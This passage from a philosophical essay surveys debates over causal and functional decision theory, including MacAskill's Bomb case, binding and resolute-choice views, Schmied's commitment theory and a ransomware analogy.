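In the comments, Schwarz proposed a different test for decision theories, which compares how well followers of each theory do in many different problems. His test ignores how they got into those problems, while Demski's takes it into account. CDT does better in Bomb by Schwarz's test because the comparison starts with the bomb already in the box. Schwarz said he couldn't prove that his test was the more adequate one. So even after separating acts from policies, the two sides still disagree about which of them a theory of rational choice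 should assess.

Schwarz also doubts that FDT is about which dispositions are useful to the person who has them. In a case he calls Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he has children and is miserable. But his own disposition played no part in his birth. Someone designing him to have a good life would have made him disposed to stay childless.

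Schwarz suggests that if we want people who refuse blackmail, we should change what they care about. Donald might be so proud that he would rather expose Stormy and suffer for it than give in. Refusing would then be the rational choice under CDT.

The same approach would be drastic in Bomb. CDT would recommend taking Left, the box with the bomb, only if the agent valued sticking to her policy at more than D − $100, which is $9,999,900 if D is $10 million. If she did value it that much, taking Left would satisfy even Guaranteed Payoffs.

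### Would a causal decision theorist switch to FDT?

Demski thinks the critics miss his main argument when they separate the levels. In his view, the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should choose the best acts. He argues that CDT and EDT fail this requirement by their own standards, because their followers would often choose FDT if they could pick a procedure for later problems, while a follower of FDT would keep FDT.

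Suppose a causal decision theorist will face Newcomb's problem next month, with a predictor who will examine her next week and is right 99% of the time. Today she can take a pill that will make her follow FDT. She can expect $990,000 if she takes it and $11,000 if she doesn't. The pill will affect what the predictor finds, so CDT recommends taking it.

She would also take the pill if she expected to face Bomb and the predictor had not yet simulated her, as long as D was below the break-even value. This gives her a reason to become someone who takes Left, but she can still think that taking Left will be irrational. MacAskill makes a similar point about utilitarianism. Some people would do less good if they learned that it was true, but that doesn't make it false.

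Demski replied that distinguishing the levels clarifies his argument but does not block it. He was cautious about how much the argument shows, since other theories might also endorse themselves and he was not certain that FDT fully does. The pill that a causal decision theorist would design also would not quite produce FDT, because she has no causal reason to honour predictions that someone has already made.

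Another defence of CDT is that an agent without such a pill is just unlucky. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the underlying idea the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves to a future course of action. Meacham traces the idea to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who used an example with no predictor.

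Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts one of the halves in half, and so on forever. Within two minutes he offers Eve every piece, one at a time. Each piece gives her utility equal to its share of the apple, but she loses 10 units if she takes infinitely many pieces. One more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so whatever she does with the others, she is better off taking the piece in front of her. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first twenty pieces, she would have almost 1.

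Under the Binding Principle, Eve's loss does not count against her decision theory. A causal decision theorist could say the same about the $100 she pays in Bomb, since she would have bound herself to take Left if she could have done so in time. Meacham thinks we should reject the principle.

He also distinguishes binding that gives the agent an extra option, such as a pill, from binding that gives her the willpower to carry out her plans. Willpower alone would not help a causal decision theorist, because she would stop following CDT as soon as she carried out a plan that it forbids.

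### Four older views about costly plans

Long before anyone proposed FDT, philosophers discussed plans that become harmful to carry out. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make yourself irrational, but that what you then do is still irrational. MacAskill's view is close to this, but he dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational.

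David Gauthier went further in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He held that a disposition is rational if an agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other, and that it is rational to act on such a disposition. Schwarz criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for not mentioning this proposal, which he thought FDT closely resembled. Gauthier narrowed his view in a 1994 essay, "Assure and Threaten", where he held that an agent should carry out a plan only if she can expect to do better by continuing with it than if she had never adopted it.

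Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice is about plans an agent has actually made. If she has adopted a good plan, it can be rational to carry it out even when she would now prefer to do something else.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory requires her to do what she would have bound herself to do given her initial beliefs, even if she never made a plan. Schmied says it seems to give the same recommendations as FDT, apart from differences over counterfactuals.

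Their verdicts in Bomb depend on whether the agent resolved to take Left before the simulation:

| View | She resolved to take Left | She made no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Right | Right |
| Gauthier (1986) | Left | Left, if she has the disposition anyway |
| Gauthier (1994) | Right | Right |
| McClennen | Left | Right |
| Meacham | Left | Left |

MacAskill does not mention any earlier plan, so the last column fits his story best. On Gauthier's later view, the agent should take Right, because an agent who sees a bomb would have been better off without the policy of taking Left.

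Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some of them start from MacAskill's distinction between judging acts and judging procedures, and conclude that it is rational to follow a beneficial procedure even when this conflicts with the agent's current preferences. So people can accept the distinction and still disagree about Bomb, because they may disagree about whether an act can be rational because the procedure behind it is.

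### Commitment theory

Schmied's July 2026 proposal was meant to let both sides keep most of what they wanted. He starts with a predictor who threatens to reveal something embarrassing unless you pay $100, and who makes the threat only if he expects you to pay. Everyone agrees that you should commit in advance to refusing if you can. Schmied therefore invites readers to make one "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. He calls this commitment tautologically good.

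Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study which choices the great commitment covers. Schmied describes commitment theory as the study of how we should "force our future selves to be irrational". An agent who has made the commitment takes the bomb in Bomb*, as she would under FDT, but we don't have to call her choice rational. Like McClennen's theory, this one requires her to have actually made a commitment, but the commitment is general, so she need not have foreseen the boxes.

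Wei Dai objected that this gives up too much. He cares more about what "rational" means than about making FDT's recommendations easier to accept, and he still hopes for an account on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two facets. He also described his framing as a way to start conversations and doesn't think it ultimately works. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series the post belongs to, starts with this framing and goes on to argue that the metaphysical claims behind FDT are true.

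Calling the commitment tautologically good also raises a problem. Suppose the agent makes it the day after the predictor simulates her. It covers Bomb, because committing earlier would have been good, but it can no longer affect what is in the box. If she finds a bomb, her new commitment makes her die painfully when she could have lost only $100. She would do better to make a narrower commitment that excludes predictions already made, and she would then take Right.

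Schmied responds to this problem by saying that nobody has predicted real people accurately enough, before they made the commitment, for the difference to matter. That is probably true of his readers, but MacAskill's agent has met such a predictor. For her, the great commitment is clearly worth making only if she makes it before the simulation.

### Bomb as ransomware

Five days before Schmied's post, the self-described academic decision theorist who proposed a pragmatic version of FDT compared Bomb to a ransomware attack. (One sentence in the post has the predictor plant a bomb if she predicts Left, which reverses MacAskill's rule, but the comparison uses the correct one.)

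A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. The company can pay, or refuse and suffer a much larger loss. If it refuses, the criminal has wasted his effort and risks police attention, so he tries to predict the company's response before he attacks. Encrypting the data corresponds to planting the bomb, and paying corresponds to taking Right.

Suppose the criminal gains $100 if the company pays and loses $50 if it refuses. He should attack only if he thinks the chance of payment is above one in three, so he attacks companies he expects to pay and leaves the others alone. Once in a trillion trillion times, he misjudges a company that would refuse, and it loses its data. The post considers the company's policy good despite this loss.

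The criminal's $50 loss is an addition to MacAskill's story. It gives the predictor a motive to spare those who would refuse, but it doesn't change the agent's payoffs.

Macé, one of the researchers who proposed open-minded updatelessness, generalizes this comparison. Macé says a problem with a perfect predictor can be treated as a two-player game in which the agent moves first and the predictor observes her move and makes the best response. Soares's correspondent in the 2017 exchange published by MIRI similarly suggested that FDT might be a way to turn ambiguous problems into well-defined games, which game theorists could then solve by their usual methods.

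But the result depends on who moves first. If the company can first sign a contract that makes payment impossible, the criminal leaves it alone. If it decides only after he has encrypted the data, paying is cheaper, and a criminal who foresees this will attack. Treating the agent in Bomb as the first mover assumes that her response was settled before the prediction, whereas a causal decision theorist thinks she is choosing now. The post accepts that the comparison does not show which side is right about rationality, and says that game theorists have long argued about whether to honour commitments that no longer benefit whoever made them.

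The comparison also makes refusing seem more sensible than it is in Bomb. A real company that refuses to pay may discourage the next attack, but MacAskill's agent will never meet another predictor. A better comparison would be a company that is about to shut down and whose refusal nobody will hear about. Its managers would have much less reason to refuse and lose the data.

### The leg again

Bentham's Bulldog's case of the long sleep is a useful test for both proposals. The predictor wakes you only if she expects you to cut off your leg thirty years later, and she is right 99.9% of the time. If waking up is worth W to you and losing the leg costs L, being willing to cut it off is the better policy when:

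0.999 × (W − L) > 0.001 × W

This holds as long as L is less than about 99.9% of W.

Someone who made the great commitment before falling asleep must therefore cut off her leg. Bentham's Bulldog could accept much of this account, since he grants that something like FDT might describe the dispositions we would timelessly want to have. He objects to calling the act rational, which commitment theory doesn't do.

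But suppose she first hears of commitment theory ten years after waking. If she makes the great commitment then, she will have to cut off her leg in another twenty years to meet a condition for waking up, although she is already awake. She would lose a leg and gain nothing. She may reason that the predictor is rarely wrong, so being awake suggests that she will cut off her leg anyway. But evidence that she will do it doesn't give a causal decision theorist a reason to do it.

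The ransomware comparison fits this case less well. A company that would refuse to pay rarely loses its data, because its policy deters the attack, but a sleeper who would cut off her leg has to do it almost every time she wakes. Her situation is more like owing a debt to a lender who died long ago without heirs, except that she may never have agreed to the loan.

Under Gauthier's later view, the agent in Bomb should pay the $100, but the sleeper should cut off her leg, because without the disposition to do so she would almost certainly never have woken up. Under McClennen's theory, she can keep the leg unless she had resolved beforehand to cut it off. But without such a resolution, or something else that would have led her to cut it off, she would probably still be asleep.
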